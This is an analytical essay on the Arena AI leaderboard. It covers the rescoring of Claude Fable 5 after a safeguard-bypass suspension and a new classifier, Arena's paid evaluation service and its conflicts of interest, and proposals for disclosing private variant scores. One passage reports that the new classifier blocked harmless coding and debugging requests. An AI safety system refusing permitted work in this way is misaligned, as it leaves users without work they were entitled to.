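In July 2026, Arena rescored Claude Fable 5 using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but the date matches a change in the model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Arena listed it the next day. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July. The same day, Arena (2026) announced that the model had returned and invited visitors to vote on it.

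The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said it would send blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 that returned in July could therefore answer some questions differently from the one people had voted on in June, and Arena probably discarded the June votes for that reason. If Arena had been correcting for pre-release testing, it could have kept the votes from 9 to 12 June, because Anthropic had already released the model by then.

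Arena left the text board off its list of rescored boards, even though people also ask about code there. Arena may have thought the classifier mattered less on that board, or it may have changed that board's score without recording it.

Rescoring cannot solve the problem permanently. As The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so any score measured with the safeguards in place describes "a moving target". Arena would have to learn of each change and decide whether it was large enough to require another rescoring.

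Still, the episode shows that Arena can score a model on fresh votes when it wants to. By early September, Fable 5 had been publicly available for about 70 days and had 27,189 votes on the text board, or about 380 a day. At that rate, a leading model would collect 2,000 fresh votes in five to six days. Arena could do this for every model with a preliminary score, though less popular models would have to wait longer.

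The main drawback is the delay at launch. Providers want a high rank to advertise when they release a model, and under this method they would have none until the following week. This would matter little to readers, but it might lead a provider to test somewhere else.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the board

When the audit appeared, Arena had only begun to work out how it would earn money. In announcing that it was becoming a company, LMArena wrote that it had not "fully worked out the business model" but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025, two days before it introduced the preliminary tag.

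LMArena sells detailed analyses of how a model performs with its community, along with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. In June 2026, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue, the current rate of income projected over a full year, had passed $100 million. Constantin reported that customers pay for what they use, which makes that income less secure than a year's subscriptions would be.

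The investment research firm Sacra says this revenue grows with the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer runs. Sacra infers from how fast revenue grew that the early income came from a few large customers, mainly leading laboratories and big companies. Felicis, an Arena investor, wrote that "the world's leading model developers" use the service. Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks, and probably depends heavily on a few of them.

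This gives Arena a financial reason to resist a cap on private variants. If a provider paid per vote and wanted 3,000 votes for each of 27 variants, it would buy 81,000 votes per round of testing. With a cap of three variants, it would buy only 9,000, or 89% fewer. Arena's public rules don't say which private tests providers pay for, so the actual loss could be much smaller. But Arena had little or no such income when Singh and colleagues proposed the cap, and it now earns more when laboratories test more.

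The paid service may also strengthen the suspected loop. In May 2025, providers could request a sample of the votes on their own models, and the rules mentioned no fee. A provider with a large budget can now buy deeper analysis of what voters like. LMArena promised "flexible pricing" for open-weight models and nonprofit institutions, which would reduce this advantage if the discounts are large enough. It has published no prices, so it's hard to tell whether a university group could afford the same analysis as Google.

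Arena says its customers can't buy a better rank. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, "with no preferential treatment", to keep the leaderboard free and to score public models "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep "key datasets" public and to reserve a "sizable portion" of sampling for public and open-source models. In the TechCrunch podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, the founders discussed what they mean by "structural neutrality" and whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic creates a conflict of interest.

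The answer is convincing about the votes. Visitors don't know which models they are comparing and have no reason to care who pays Arena. There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a customer's score. But Arena decides how many variants a provider may test, when a score stops being preliminary, and which votes to discard. It could apply these rules equally to every company and still choose rules that suit its largest customers.

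Bond-rating agencies have a similar conflict, since the companies that issue the bonds usually pay for the ratings. Arena could reduce its own conflict by naming its paying customers on the leaderboard and letting an outside panel set the rules for private testing. If it also released the full vote data, researchers could at least check whether paying companies' models appeared in more battles than others with similar scores.

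### Whether Arena should publish every score

By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests, according to LMArena (2025), and had evaluated more than 400 models in total. Publishing every score would have made many more results public. Singh and colleagues see "no reasonable scientific justification" for letting providers choose which results to disclose.

They do accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Visitors can try models early, and voters can't judge an unreleased model fairly if they know who made it. In its FAQ, Arena adds that companies test many variations privately anyway, and that Arena lets the public take part. This is a good argument for running the tests, but the public only supplies the votes and never sees the results.

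Keeping the results secret is easier to defend. A company might stop submitting experimental models if poor scores stayed public permanently, and rivals could use the scores to judge how close the company was to a breakthrough. Readers could also mistake an abandoned experiment for a product. After Maverick, Arena had good reason to keep models that nobody can use off its main leaderboard.

If large companies did leave, the leaderboard might become more accurate. Google could choose among its variants with its own testers and bring only the winner to Arena. Arena's voters would have had no part in that choice, so their votes would score the model fairly. But visitors would lose their early look at new models, and a small company without its own testers would lose its cheapest way to find out what people like. An outright ban on private testing would therefore hurt the providers the audit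 was meant to help, while a cap of three variants would hardly affect them.

Another reason to cap the tests is what providers learn from them. In a June 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena told visitors that providers learn from their feedback which phrasing sounds more helpful and "what tone feels more human". Some of this makes chatbots more pleasant to use, but a company that can try 27 tones will find the one Arena's voters like best more reliably than a company that tries one, and it would keep that knowledge even if the scores were published afterwards.

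Arena could keep most of the benefits of secrecy and still disclose much more. When a provider releases a model, Arena could state how many variants the provider had tested for that launch. Some months later, when the variants' scores no longer reveal much about future products, Arena could publish all the scores in a separate file under anonymous labels, so that nobody would confuse the failed variants with products.

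Arena's May 2025 rules allowed it to release votes on models that had never reached the public leaderboard, with their names replaced by "anonymous". The 2026 rules no longer mention this option. Restoring it would not fully address the audit's criticism, because readers would also need to know which anonymous variants came from the same provider. Arena could give all the variants from one launch a shared code, though people might guess which company was behind them. After the launch, that risk seems small compared with leaving readers unable to tell whether a winning score came from one attempt or 50.
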